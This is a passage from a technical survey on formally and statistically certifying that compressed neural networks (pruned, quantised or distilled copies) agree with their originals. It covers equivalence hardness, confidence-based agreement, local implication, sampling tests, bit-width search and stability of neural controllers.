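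All the requirements are now strict inequalities, and each can take the form "this quantity is below zero". Let d(x) be the largest of the quantities. A ReLU network can compute it, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). In slightly simplified form, the two classifiers are

f1(x) = (1, −1) and f2(x) = (d(x), −d(x))

The first network always chooses class 1, and the second chooses class 2 exactly when d(x) < 0. The two networks are therefore top-1 equivalent if and only if no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses, so any algorithm that decides top-1 equivalence can solve 3SAT.

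A similar construction works for ε-equivalence if the requirements allow equality. Let f1(x) = 0 and f2(x) = ReLU(ε − ReLU(d(x))). The outputs differ by ε when d(x) ≤ 0 and by less than ε otherwise.

These results show that the two properties are equally hard in the worst case. On actual networks, difference tracking helps with only one of them.

### Why tracking differences doesn't help

VeryDiff checks top-1 equivalence in each region with linear programs. For each ordered pair of classes k and j, one program maximises f2's score for j minus its score for k over the values in the zonotopes where f1 scores k highest. If no maximum is positive, the networks agree on that region. Ten classes require 90 programs.

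When Teuber and colleagues switched off difference tracking, VeryDiff's proof count rose from 885 to 895 on pruned MNIST networks, and from 1,401 to 1,433 on MNIST networks retrained after pruning. The typical query also took less time. But for ε-equivalence, the same change eliminated most of VeryDiff's MNIST proofs.

To see why, let m1 be the lead of class k over class j in f1, and m2 the same lead in f2. Top-1 equivalence requires m2 ≥ 0 wherever k is f1's top class, but there we know only that m1 ≥ 0. If tracking establishes that m1 − m2 ≤ 0.5, it follows only that m2 ≥ −0.5. The difference bound would be enough on its own only if it showed that f2's lead is never smaller than f1's, which is unlikely for a compressed copy. Teuber and colleagues conclude that this limitation applies to difference tracking in general, not just to zonotopes. Tracking also takes time that VeryDiff could otherwise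 spend splitting the input region.

One remedy is to require agreement only where m1 ≥ 0.5. The same difference bound then proves that m2 ≥ 0.

### Agreement where the original is confident

Teuber and colleagues express this minimum lead as a confidence. Classifiers usually turn their scores z into confidences with the *softmax* function:

confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

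Two networks are *δ-top-1 equivalent* on a region if they choose the same class on every input in the region where f1's confidence in some class is at least δ. Here δ is between ½ and 1 and is not a limit on inputs or outputs. Deciding whether two networks have this property is also coNP-hard.

Softmax isn't linear, so VeryDiff replaces it with a condition on the lead. If the confidence in class i is at least δ, then (1 − δ)·exp(zᵢ) is at least δ times the sum of all the other exponentials, and so at least δ·exp(zⱼ) for each rival j. Taking logarithms gives

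zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

Together with the 2τ rule, this shows how large an output difference each threshold can tolerate.

| Confidence δ | Lead of at least | Same class if τ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.29 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.45 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁷ | 16.12 | 8.05 |

The table can also be read in reverse, from ε to confidence. VeryDiff's ε-equivalence proofs for MNIST used ε = 1. If softmax follows the last layer, these proofs already imply that the two networks make the same decision wherever the original network's confidence is at least 88.1%.

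The condition on the lead is exact for two classes and a relaxation for more. With five classes and δ = 0.9, the other four classes can each trail the top class by exactly 2.20, which leaves it with a confidence of only 69%. VeryDiff must therefore also prove agreement on some inputs that the property doesn't cover. The relaxation is sound but can produce false counterexamples. The gap between δ and the lowest confidence the condition allows shrinks from 21 percentage points at δ = 0.9 to 3 at δ = 0.99. An earlier method by Athavale and colleagues approximated softmax with 35 line segments and, with five classes, had to lower every threshold by at least 33 percentage points.

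### Particle jets at CERN

Teuber and colleagues tested the property on networks that sort particle jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in CERN's Large Hadron Collider, into five classes. Small networks are useful for this because the collider's first stage of event selection runs on custom hardware with strict time limits. The researchers started with four networks, each with 16 inputs and between 40 and 160 hidden neurons, and made 40 copies by pruning 10% to 50% of the neurons and briefly retraining. The input regions reached up to three standard deviations in every input, far more than a small neighbourhood of one data point. Testing the 40 copies with five region sizes and eight thresholds gave 1,600 queries, each with a limit of ten minutes.

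VeryDiff certified 77 queries and α,β-CROWN certified 18. On the queries that both tools certified, of which there were at most 18, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5. α,β-CROWN found a guarantee for only ten of the 40 copies. VeryDiff proved a lower threshold for seven of those ten and the same threshold for the other three, where neither tool proved a threshold below 1 − 10⁻⁷.

VeryDiff found true counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries, which shows that most of them were false. This is partly because some of the copies were poor. Accuracy had fallen from about 75% to below 57% in 17 of the 40 copies.

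VeryDiff certified 73 queries without difference tracking, so tracking explains little of its lead over α,β-CROWN. The table compares the number of proofs with and without tracking for networks that include rice grain classifiers.

| Networks | Queries | With tracking | Without tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets, pruned and retrained | 1,600 | 77 | 73 |
| Rice, pruned only | 640 | 236 | 200 |
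| Rice, pruned and retrained | 1,152 | 347 | 339 |

Tracking had a larger effect on speed. At δ = 0.99, it made jet proofs up to 677 times faster. For one lightly pruned network at δ = 0.9, VeryDiff finished in 300 seconds with tracking, but without it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes, despite making four times as many splits. The benefit shrinks as δ approaches 1, where few inputs remain to check, and should disappear near 0.5, where the property becomes ordinary top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues suspect that tracking helps most between 0.5 and 0.9.

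### Can the confidence be trusted?

A network's confidence may be poorly *calibrated*, meaning that it doesn't match how often the network is right. For example, its confidence might be 99% on inputs where it is right only 80% of the time. A guarantee for confident inputs would then cover many wrong answers.

Teuber and colleagues reply that equivalence verification already assumes the original network and its confidence can be trusted, and that other researchers are working on training calibrated networks. Their reply is sound for agreement between the networks, because the copy matches the original's confident answers whether or not they are right. A user who accepts the original's mistakes therefore gets no new ones on inputs where the original is confident.

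Calibration affects which inputs the guarantee covers. A common way to calibrate a network is to divide all its scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 leaves every predicted class unchanged, but 90% confidence now requires a lead of 4.4 in the old scores instead of 2.2, so the guarantee covers fewer inputs at the same threshold. An underconfident network can even pass because it never reaches the threshold. It would help to report the share of real data above the threshold along with the certificate.

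The original network is also harder to trust on large regions. Developers measure calibration on real data, but a box that spans several standard deviations in 16 inputs contains many combinations that no real jet would produce.

### Local implication

Top-1 equivalence fails even if the copy differs from the original only by correcting one of its mistakes. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2025) proposes a one-directional property. Network f1 *locally implies* f2 on a region if f2 is right on every input in the region where f1 is right. A network is right on an input if it predicts c, the true class of the sample at the region's centre.

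Their method compares the two networks' leads of class c over each rival j:

(f2,c − f2,j) − (f1,c − f1,j)

If this expression is never negative for any rival, f2's lead is always at least as large as f1's, so f2 is right whenever f1 is. A single linear program contains both networks, a shared input and a relaxation of each ReLU, and its minimum is a sound lower bound on the expression. Only the networks' outputs have to correspond, so they can have different numbers of layers. The program could also handle a quantised input if the limits −Δ ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ Δ replaced the equation x1 = x2.

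Analysing the networks together gave much narrower ranges for this expression than analysing them separately when the two networks had similar weights. The table shows how much narrower the ranges were for pruned copies, quantised copies, and *distilled* networks, which learn to imitate the original but have their own weights.

| Copy | MNIST, radius 0.001 | MNIST, radius 0.01 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.001 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.01 |
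|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 93.3% | 84.2% | 90.9% | 74.4% |
| Quantised | 98.7% | 87.2% | 98.2% | 75.2% |
| Distilled | 32.8% | 30.9% | 8.8% | 7.0% |

Debbas and colleagues found almost no benefit from a shared input on ACAS Xu networks. The much smaller regions here probably explain the difference.

The test is stricter than implication, as Baninajjar and colleagues acknowledge. If f1's lead is 5 and f2's is 4, both networks are right but the test fails. The test also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all of a network's scores changes none of its decisions, but wherever the original network is right, the doubled network passes the test against it, while the original fails against the doubled one.

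This matters in one of their own experiments, which compared an ordinary network with two trained to resist attacks, one against weak attacks and one against strong ones. At radius 0.001, single-network verification proved all three right throughout every region, so each network implies the other two on every sample. Yet the test confirmed only 57% of the implications from the ordinary network to each of the others, and at most 1% in the reverse direction. Between the two resistant networks, it confirmed 42% in one direction and 20% in the other. Baninajjar and colleagues see these results as evidence of real differences that the robustness scores don't show. The networks do differ at radius 0.04, where certified accuracy was 17% for the ordinary network, 29% for the one trained against weak attacks and 87% for the one trained against strong attacks. The test therefore gives information about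 the size of the leads, but a low percentage doesn't mean that implication fails.

Scale may also explain the results for distilled networks. On MNIST, the test more often showed that the original network implies the distilled one when the distillation *temperature* was higher. Training divides the scores by this temperature, so a higher temperature encourages larger scores. The distilled networks' leads were on average 18 to 19 larger than the original's, which makes the test easy to pass in that direction.

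The medical experiments used brain recordings from 23 people with epilepsy and heart recordings from 14 people with at least two types of heartbeat. For a wearable monitor, the useful guarantee is that the copy detects every seizure or abnormal heartbeat that the original detects. For pruned and quantised copies, the test more often proved the reverse in both datasets, that the original is right whenever the copy is. Distilled networks did better than the original on the heart data but not on the brain data. The number of proofs fell as the regions grew, and Baninajjar and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall was due to smaller leads rather than the looser relaxation.

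## Statistical certificates when a worst-case proof is out of reach

A single permitted input that breaks the bound makes a worst-case proof impossible, and on large networks the relaxations are often too loose to prove even a true bound. A weaker claim may still be provable: the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the inputs. This claim needs a probability distribution over the inputs, for example one that makes every point in a box equally likely. For a random input X, it is

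P(|f1(X) − f2(X)| ≤ ε) ≥ γ

If the input link is an exact rule such as rounding, x1 determines x2, so a distribution for x1 is enough. If the link only limits the gap between the inputs, the distribution must also cover x2.

### Calculated and sampled probabilities

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) distinguishes two ways to establish such a probability. *Analytical* methods calculate it from proven bounds on the network. The result is certain if the bounds are sound and the inputs follow the stated distribution, but loose bounds give a low γ. *Sampling* methods run the networks on random inputs and count the failures. They work on any network that can be run, but their conclusion has some chance of being wrong. For example, if two networks disagree on 1% of inputs, the probability that 100 random inputs show no disagreement is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

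Both methods allow failures on the remaining share 1 − γ, and an attacker can look for those inputs. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers. The first has no misclassified inputs very close to a given image but misclassifies most of the surrounding region, so it is safer than the second against an attacker who can make only tiny changes. The second has a misclassified input nearby but few overall, so it is safer against random noise.

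### From linear bounds to a probability

SimCert is an analytical method for an original network and its compressed copy. It tracks the difference layer by layer to obtain two linear functions of the input, with

δL(x) ≤ f1(x) − f2(x) ≤ δU(x)

The tracking starts from an input difference of zero, so the published method covers identical inputs but not quantised ones.

Li, Song and Li replace a deleted neuron with a dummy neuron that outputs zero, so the difference between the two is the original neuron's whole output. The dummy's outgoing weights have no effect, so they can be set equal to the original's, which removes the weight error there.

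The output difference can exceed ε in size only if δU is above ε or δL is below −ε. Therefore

P(|f1(X) − f2(X)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − P(δU(X) > ε) − P(δL(X) < −ε)

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already calculated probabilities from linear bounds in this way, but for the robustness of one network. If the inputs are few and independent, combining their distributions one at a time gives the distribution of a linear function of them. For many inputs, *PROVEN* uses Hoeffding's inequality instead.

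### Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

Both inequalities limit the probability that a random quantity exceeds its mean by t or more. For a linear function with weights cᵢ, whose independent inputs each range over an interval of width K, the limits are

Hoeffding: exp(−2t² / (K²·Σcᵢ²))

Bernstein: exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

Here σ² is the variance of the function, and M is the most that any single input can move it from its mean. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the ranges, so its bound has to hold even for inputs that are always at one end of their range or the other. Uniformly distributed inputs have only a third of that variance. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance, which makes it tighter for these inputs when t is small, but the term 2Mt/3 can make it looser than Hoeffding's when t is large.

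Bernstein's inequality has an advantage over Hoeffding's when the variance is small *relative to the range*, which uniform inputs provide even for a single network. Li, Song and Li chose Bernstein's inequality because the difference between a network and its compressed copy varies little, but this only partly explains the advantage, since Hoeffding's bound also improves when the weights cᵢ are small.

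Their printed theorem defines M as the largest deviation of the whole linear function. With several inputs, that definition would make the statistical certificate pointless, because proving a probability of 99.99% would require t to be at least 6.1M, and no input could then break the limit. Their experiments certify larger regions than a worst-case analysis does, which suggests that the code uses the definition given above.

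Their one-dimensional example has x uniform on [−1, 1], ε = 0.5 and the bounds

δL(x) = 0.09x − 0.45 and δU(x) = 0.03x + 0.40

| Method | Limit on P(δU > 0.5) | Limit on P(δL < −0.5) | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.139 |
| Bernstein | 0.021 | 0.743 | 0.236 |
| Direct calculation | 0 | 0.222 | 0.778 |

By direct calculation, δU never exceeds 0.43, and δL is below −0.5 only when x < −5/9, which is 22.2% of the range. Both inequalities are therefore very loose here, and Bernstein's is worse for the upper limit. The value 0.778 is itself a lower bound on the true probability, because the actual difference may stay well inside the two lines.

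### SimCert's tests

On ACAS Xu, Li, Song and Li computed lower and upper limits on the probability of similarity for all 45 networks, at ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Bernstein's inequality gave closer limits than Hoeffding's in most cases at ε = 0.1 and in nearly all at 0.01. A smaller ε usually means a smaller t, and Bernstein's inequality does best when t is small. These networks have only five inputs, so direct calculation would probably have been practical and tighter than either inequality.

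In the MNIST experiments, 15 pixels could vary, and the goal was to find the largest radius at which a share γ of inputs was certain to satisfy the bound. The networks had three or four layers of 1,024 neurons.

| Share γ | Three layers, Hoeffding | Three layers, Bernstein | Four layers, Hoeffding | Four layers, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.093 | 0.153 | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 0.051 | 0.083 | 0.029 | 0.046 |
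| 99.99% | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The radii grew by 44% to 64%. Only the last row is close to a safety guarantee, and Hoeffding's inequality is a weak baseline there. Reaching 99.99% with it requires t to be at least 4.29 times (K/2)·√(Σcᵢ²), but 15 inputs can change a linear function by at most √15 ≈ 3.87 times that amount. So whenever Hoeffding's inequality gives 99.99%, the same linear bounds already prove the limit for every input.

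The CIFAR-10 test includes a worst-case comparison computed with NeuroDiff. The network had five layers of 2,048 neurons, and 30 pixels could vary. The value of ε was larger for more heavily pruned copies.

| Pruned | ε | Worst-case radius | Hoeffding, 99.99% | Bernstein, 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
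| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Giving up the guarantee on 0.01% of inputs enlarged the radius by 9% to 20%. The gain is modest, probably because treating the input as random tightens only the part of a linear bound that depends on the input. Relaxation error also adds a constant, which stays the same. Weng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in single MNIST networks, where the gain over a worst-case analysis fell from 76% with two layers to 34% with four.

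Branch and bound can reduce the relaxation error. Wang and Tsiotras split the problem into cases by the signs of neurons' weighted sums, bound the probability of each case and add up the results. They proved that this is sound and complete for ReLU networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the input region instead, guided by samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Both methods handle one network, but a product network would let them bound the difference between two networks.

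### Testing two models as black boxes

Sampling needs no access to the weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, use it to compare a classifier with its compiled version, which a compiler has translated for particular hardware. The property concerns decisions rather than scores. If p is the probability that the two models choose different classes for the same random input, the user sets a threshold θ and a margin η, and the test returns one of three verdicts:

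- "yes", meaning p ≤ θ
- "no", meaning p > θ + η
- "none", meaning that the evidence supports neither

The probability of a wrong "yes" is at most a chosen error budget, such as 1%, and so is that of a wrong "no".

Testing whether p is below a threshold takes far fewer samples than estimating p precisely. Baluta and colleagues calculate that a standard estimate of p to within 0.0005 with 99% confidence takes more than 55 million samples. But 4,603 samples without a disagreement are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that p ≤ 0.001, because if p were larger, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be less than 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, which is just under 0.01.

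ProCerDCL draws samples until its interval of plausible values for p lies entirely at or below θ or entirely above θ + η. Checking the interval repeatedly makes a wrong verdict by chance more likely, so Li, Zhang and colleagues use wider intervals that stay valid across all the checks. If the test reaches a maximum number of samples first, it returns "none". In 10,000 simulated runs with p outside the range from θ to θ + η, the test never gave a wrong verdict.

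The guarantee assumes that the samples are independent and that each model always returns the same output for the same input. The second assumption can fail on real hardware. For one MNIST network, 4 of 25,088 decisions changed when the compiled model processed images one at a time instead of in batches of 256. The certificate therefore applies only to the batch size used in the test.

The main two-model experiment covered 21 image-classification tasks, with 20 images per task and two compilers. The test added random noise to each image and checked whether the models disagreed on more than 0.1% of the noisy versions. It returned "yes" in 817 of the 840 cases, "none" in 19 and "no" in 4. The median case took 13,312 samples, each run through both models. Some of the models were vision transformers, which are much larger than the networks in the worst-case comparisons.

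Stricter thresholds quickly require many more samples. At θ = 0.01%, the test certified 113 of 199 images in four selected settings, and the hardest setting needed about two million samples per image. With half the noise radius, the test certified all 199.

### The 8-bit experiment measures robustness

For ProCerDCL's 8-bit results, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the quantised model's class for a noisy image with the original model's class for the clean image. They searched for the largest noise radius at which the two classes matched on at least 99% of samples. This measures the quantised model's robustness rather than the two models' agreement on the same noisy image, because the original was run only on clean images.

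With simulated 8-bit arithmetic, the search was conclusive on 397 of 400 images, meaning that it found a positive radius of reasonable size, not that it proved agreement. In two of the three failures, quantisation had already changed the class of the clean image. With real 8-bit engines, the search was conclusive on 199 of 200 images.

A repeat on a second type of graphics processor gave robustness radii that had a correlation of 1.000 with those from the first. This shows that the measurement is reproducible, but it is weak evidence that compilation preserves decisions. The uncompiled original gave almost the same radii as the compiled model, so the radii mostly reflect how sensitive the original network is to noise.

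Two models with the same radius can still disagree, since each may fail on a different 1% of the noisy images. If both keep the clean image's class on at least 99% of samples, they must agree on at least 98%. The direct two-model test with θ = 0.1% requires agreement on 99.9%.

Each search also tests up to 32 radii, allowing a 1% chance of error in each test. The guaranteed confidence for a whole search can therefore be as low as 68%. Dividing that 1% among the tests restores the guarantee to 99% but requires about 50% more samples.

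The experiment also shows that such a radius offers little assurance against an attacker. Certified radii were typically several times the size of the change an attack needed to alter the decision. An attack searches for the most damaging direction, which random noise in hundreds of dimensions rarely hits.

### Deciding when to trust a quantised language model

For language models, a statistical certificate can cover only the answers where the copy has a large lead. The system uses the copy's answer if the lead exceeds a threshold and otherwise runs the original. This resembles the 2τ rule, but the threshold comes from data instead of a proven bound.

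*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold by running both models on unlabelled calibration inputs. For each input, the method records the largest shift that quantisation causes in any rival's score relative to the score of the copy's top choice. With 99 inputs and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these shifts. For a new input from the same distribution, the probability that the system accepts the copy's answer *and* the answer differs from the original's is then at most 5%. However, if the system accepts only 10% of inputs, up to half of the accepted answers could differ.

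Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, limit the disagreement rate among the answers accepted from the copy. They tested 11 language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which had to accept or reject information extracted from patient records. They set the thresholds on 1,250 decisions and tested them on another 1,250. With a 5% limit, the system could use the copy's answer for at least 99.8% of decisions with 8-bit rounding and for 82% to 100% with the 4-bit NF4 format. Disagreement on the test decisions stayed below 4%.

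Despite that average, 17.4% of the "reject" decisions that the system accepted for one 4-bit model differed from the original's. Separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject" corrected this, but for three models the system then had to send every "reject" decision to the original. With a single threshold, the rate of disagreement can also exceed its limit if the mix of decisions changes after calibration. Even with separate thresholds, the guarantee covers a rate over many patients, not any particular patient.

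## How the certificates are used

Compressing a network usually produces several candidates, from a 4-bit copy to a 16-bit one. A certificate helps an engineer choose between them. The engineer sets a tolerance for the output difference, computes a bound for each candidate and keeps the smallest network whose bound is within the tolerance.

### Choosing a bit width

The one-weight example, with its original weight of 0.9, shows the procedure. The bound is the weight error plus the quantised weight times Δ.

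| Fractional bits | Δ | Copy's weight | Weight error | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.025 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.875 | 0.025 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.875 | 0.025 | 0.052 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the copy needs four fractional bits. The weight needs only three, because the fourth bit doesn't change it. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) defines a bound for copies that receive the same input as the original and quantise only the weights and biases. Here that bound would equal the weight error alone, so three bits would wrongly appear sufficient for a chip that also truncates its input.

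A finer grid can make the error larger. Suppose a network outputs 0.6x + 0.3x and a copy rounds each weight to the nearest grid value. With Δ = 0.5, both weights become 0.5, and their sum is off by 0.1. With Δ = 0.25, they become 0.5 and 0.25, and their sum is off by 0.15. A search that moves from finer to coarser grids and stops at the first failure can therefore miss a coarser grid that passes.

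The number of candidates grows quickly if each layer can have its own bit width. With 2 to 52 bits in each of seven layers, there are about 900 billion combinations. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, automated the search with a loop:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for the smallest total number of bits with which the copy chooses the same class as the original on a stored list of inputs.
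2. A verifier for C programs checks whether the two networks choose the same class throughout small regions around selected inputs.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the loop adds it to the list and starts again.

For five ACAS Xu networks, the loop ended with 5 to 14 bits per layer. For two tiny MNIST networks, with 20 and 35 hidden neurons, it found copies with 3 or 4 bits per layer when at most 10 pixels could vary, but the verifier timed out when all 784 could. The loop accepted its first candidate in every run that finished, so the tests never used the third step.

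The accuracy results show that a local proof can cover very little. One copy of a network that classifies iris flowers passed verification even though its accuracy had fallen from 93.3% to 83.3%. The proofs covered only a region around one sample of each class.

*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Quadapter, a tool that chooses bit widths one layer at a time. It first works backward from a required output property. For each layer, it computes a set of hidden values from which the rest of the original network is certain to satisfy the property. It then works forward and gives each layer the fewest fractional bits that keep its values inside that set.

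For example, suppose a hidden neuron computes z = ReLU(0.7x) for x between 0.8 and 1, and the output 2z − 1 must be at least zero. Then z must be at least 0.5. With one fractional bit, 0.7 rounds to 0.5 and z can fall to 0.4, so one bit is too few. With two bits, 0.7 rounds to 0.75 and z stays between 0.6 and 0.75, so two bits are enough.

Quadapter tests each layer separately, so it doesn't have to try the combinations. However, a coarse early layer may force later layers to use more bits, and the total may not be the smallest possible. The tests covered networks with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 512 neurons and quantised only the parameters. The guarantee concerns a property of the copy, such as robustness, and does not limit the output difference. If the chip also rounds hidden values, a search could use Zhang and colleagues' tool, QEBVerif, to check each candidate.

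Repeating such checks takes a lot of computation. *ARQ* (2024) notes that researchers have used many deterministic robustness certificates only on small networks. Randomised smoothing, a statistical method, works on larger networks, but it needs so much computation that researchers had used it only to check the network after quantisation.

### One network or a whole family

A successful proof shows that one candidate network is good enough, but failing to prove this doesn't rule out every network with the same number of bits. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) makes this point about networks built from a fixed library of low-bit steps, where verifying one compiled network can't establish a minimum error for the whole family.

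Proving that no member of the family can meet a tolerance ε requires a lower bound L on the error that the family can approach with unlimited depth. A good design gives an upper bound U on the same error. If finite depth and arithmetic change the error by at most R, meeting the tolerance is feasible when U + R ≤ ε and impossible when L − R > ε. For example, if L = 0.02, U = 0.05 and R = 0.01, a tolerance of 0.1 is feasible and one of 0.005 is impossible. A tolerance of 0.04 is undecided without tighter bounds.

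A single proof can show that every network in a family is acceptable. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020) computes how far a network's weights can change before an attacker could cause an error. If rounding changes each weight by less than that, the rounded network needs no separate proof.

An explicit formula for the error would make the search unnecessary. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) pursues one for networks whose hidden values solve an equation. A positive margin guarantees that the solution is unique, and rounding the weights can reduce this margin. According to the paper, no generally applicable bound on quantisation error exists yet, only analyses of particular architectures.

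### Running the cheap network first

A device can also use a certificate to decide, for each input, whether to trust the copy's answer. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) compute an upper limit on the copy's confidence over all inputs where its class might differ from the original's. If the copy's confidence is above this limit, its class is certain to match. Otherwise the device runs a more precise network. The limit is proved for every possible input, unlike the calibrated thresholds for quantised language models.

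A simplified version of their example has one input x. Class A scores max(0, 0.9x − 0.63), and class B always scores 0.01. The copy rounds the weight, the input and the hidden value to multiples of 1/15.

| Input x | Original's class | Copy's class | Copy's lead | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | B | A | 0.057 | run a more precise network |
| 0.72 | A | A | 0.057 | run a more precise network |
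| 0.80 | A | A | 0.123 | accept the copy's answer |

The copy switches to A at x = 0.7 and the original at about 0.711. The copy's lead is 0.057 everywhere between those points, so 0.057 is the threshold. At 0.72 the device does unnecessary work, because the networks agree there.

Computing the threshold for a real network is hard because an 8-bit ReLU is a step function with 256 pieces. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's algorithm, CoMPAQt, uses two binary variables for the ends of the function and encloses the steps between them in a parallelogram. The parallelogram can only raise the computed threshold, so the guarantee remains sound.

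On MNIST, ACAS Xu and two tabular datasets, the system was guaranteed to agree with the original on every input and needed 3.8 times less computation on average. Ordinary quantised copies, which have no such guarantee, needed 1.4 times less computation than the system. In an ACAS Xu simulation, the ordinary copies strayed 65.83 miles from the original's flight path, while the corrected system followed it precisely. The device must also store the more precise networks, so the method saves computation but not memory. For very small devices, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose a set of low-precision networks that flags any answer it can't guarantee. This set agreed with the original on 99.994% of test inputs.

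### Designing a smaller network with a guaranteed error

The similarity program of Li, Drummond and Duncan takes both networks as given. Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, turned the idea round. They treat the weights and biases of a smaller second network as unknowns and search for the values that minimise the certified error. Both networks receive the same input, so the bound has the form

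‖f1(x) − f2(x)‖² ≤ γ + γ1·‖x‖²

The constraints contain products of weights and multipliers, so the matrix inequality is nonlinear when both are unknown. The program therefore treats each product as one unknown. For a multiplier t and a weight w, it solves for t and F = t·w, then recovers w as F/t. A further convex approximation makes the search a semidefinite program. The approximation may exclude the best small network, but the bound is valid for the network that the program returns.

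The user has to choose the size of the new network. Drummond and colleagues suggest starting with a small one, solving the program, and checking the bound and the actual error. If either is too large, the user adds neurons or layers and solves again.

The first example reduces a random network with one hidden layer of ten ReLUs to smaller networks, for inputs between −10 and 10. The error bound was loose but held at every size, and it fell steadily as the smaller network grew. The largest observed error did not fall steadily, so a larger network with a better bound can perform worse in practice.

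The second example reduces a network with four layers of four neurons to one with three layers of three. The smaller network reproduced some of the original's variation. For comparison, Drummond and colleagues pruned the 32 smallest of the original's 56 weights, which left a network with a constant output of ½. The pruned network is a weak baseline because engineers normally retrain after pruning, which might have restored much of its performance.

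A device may also quantise the smaller network. A second certificate can then bound the difference between that network and its quantised copy. Adding the two bounds gives a bound on the difference between the original network and the quantised copy.

### Comparing a network with a predictive controller

The second system can be something other than a network, such as a *model predictive controller*, which uses a model of a machine to plan several steps ahead. The controller finds the plan that minimises an objective function, carries out the first action and plans again. Evaluating a network often takes less computation than repeating this optimisation, so engineers train networks to imitate such controllers.

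*Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* bounds the squared difference between the two actions by γ + γ1·‖x‖², where x is the state of the machine. The network's constraints are the usual ones for activations. The controller's constraints come from the fact that its plan is optimal. Let z be the plan, with cost zᵀHz + zᵀhx and limits Lz ≤ b that permit doing nothing. Doing nothing costs zero in this form, so the best plan costs at most zero:

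−(zᵀHz + zᵀhx) ≥ 0

The conditions for a minimum give a stronger inequality, with 2zᵀHz in place of zᵀHz, which could tighten the bound. The program also multiplies the limits b − Lz ≥ 0 by non-negative quantities from the network, such as ReLU outputs. These products link the two controllers in the same way cross products link two networks.

The test used a system with two state variables, a planning horizon of ten steps and actions between −0.1 and 0.1. The networks had one hidden layer of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 100 neurons, with ten networks of each size. The constant γ was zero in every case, so the certified difference shrinks to zero as the system approaches rest. The bounds were fairly tight for small networks and looser for large ones.

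This system returns to rest even without a controller, because its free motion shrinks by a factor of about 0.82 per step. The test therefore doesn't show whether the bounds are tight enough for a system that would be unstable on its own.

### From an output error to a stable loop

Take a system that is unstable without control, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where x⁺ is the next state and u the action. A proven controller applies u = −0.7x, which gives x⁺ = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If a replacement's action differs by e, the next state is

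x⁺ = 0.5x + e

If the bound on e is constant, such as |e| ≤ 0.1, the state enters or approaches the range within 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 of zero. If the bound shrinks with the state, such as |e| ≤ 0.3|x|, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x| and the state goes to zero. This second bound corresponds to γ = 0 and γ1 = 0.09, which is why the zero constants in the predictive-control test matter.

The state must also stay where the certificate is valid. If the bound of 0.1 holds for |x| ≤ 1, a state that starts in this range moves to at most 0.6, so it never leaves the range. The same calculation proves safety if |x| > 1 is the dangerous region.

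Linked inputs arise in such a loop because a digital controller receives a rounded measurement q(x), while the machine continues from its true state x. The relevant error is therefore e = f1(x) − f2(q(x)), which a certificate that assumes the same input for both networks would not cover. Suppose the copy keeps the gain of 0.7 and truncates x toward zero with Δ = 0.25. Then |e| is below 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, and the state eventually comes within about 0.35 of zero. It can't settle at zero from nearby, because the copy outputs zero when |x| is below 0.25 and the state then grows by 20% per step.

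With several state variables, a *Lyapunov function* takes the place of |x|. It is zero at rest and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) search for such a function with a semidefinite program that also contains the constraints on the network's activations. The result includes an ellipsoid of starting states from which the system is certain to return to rest.

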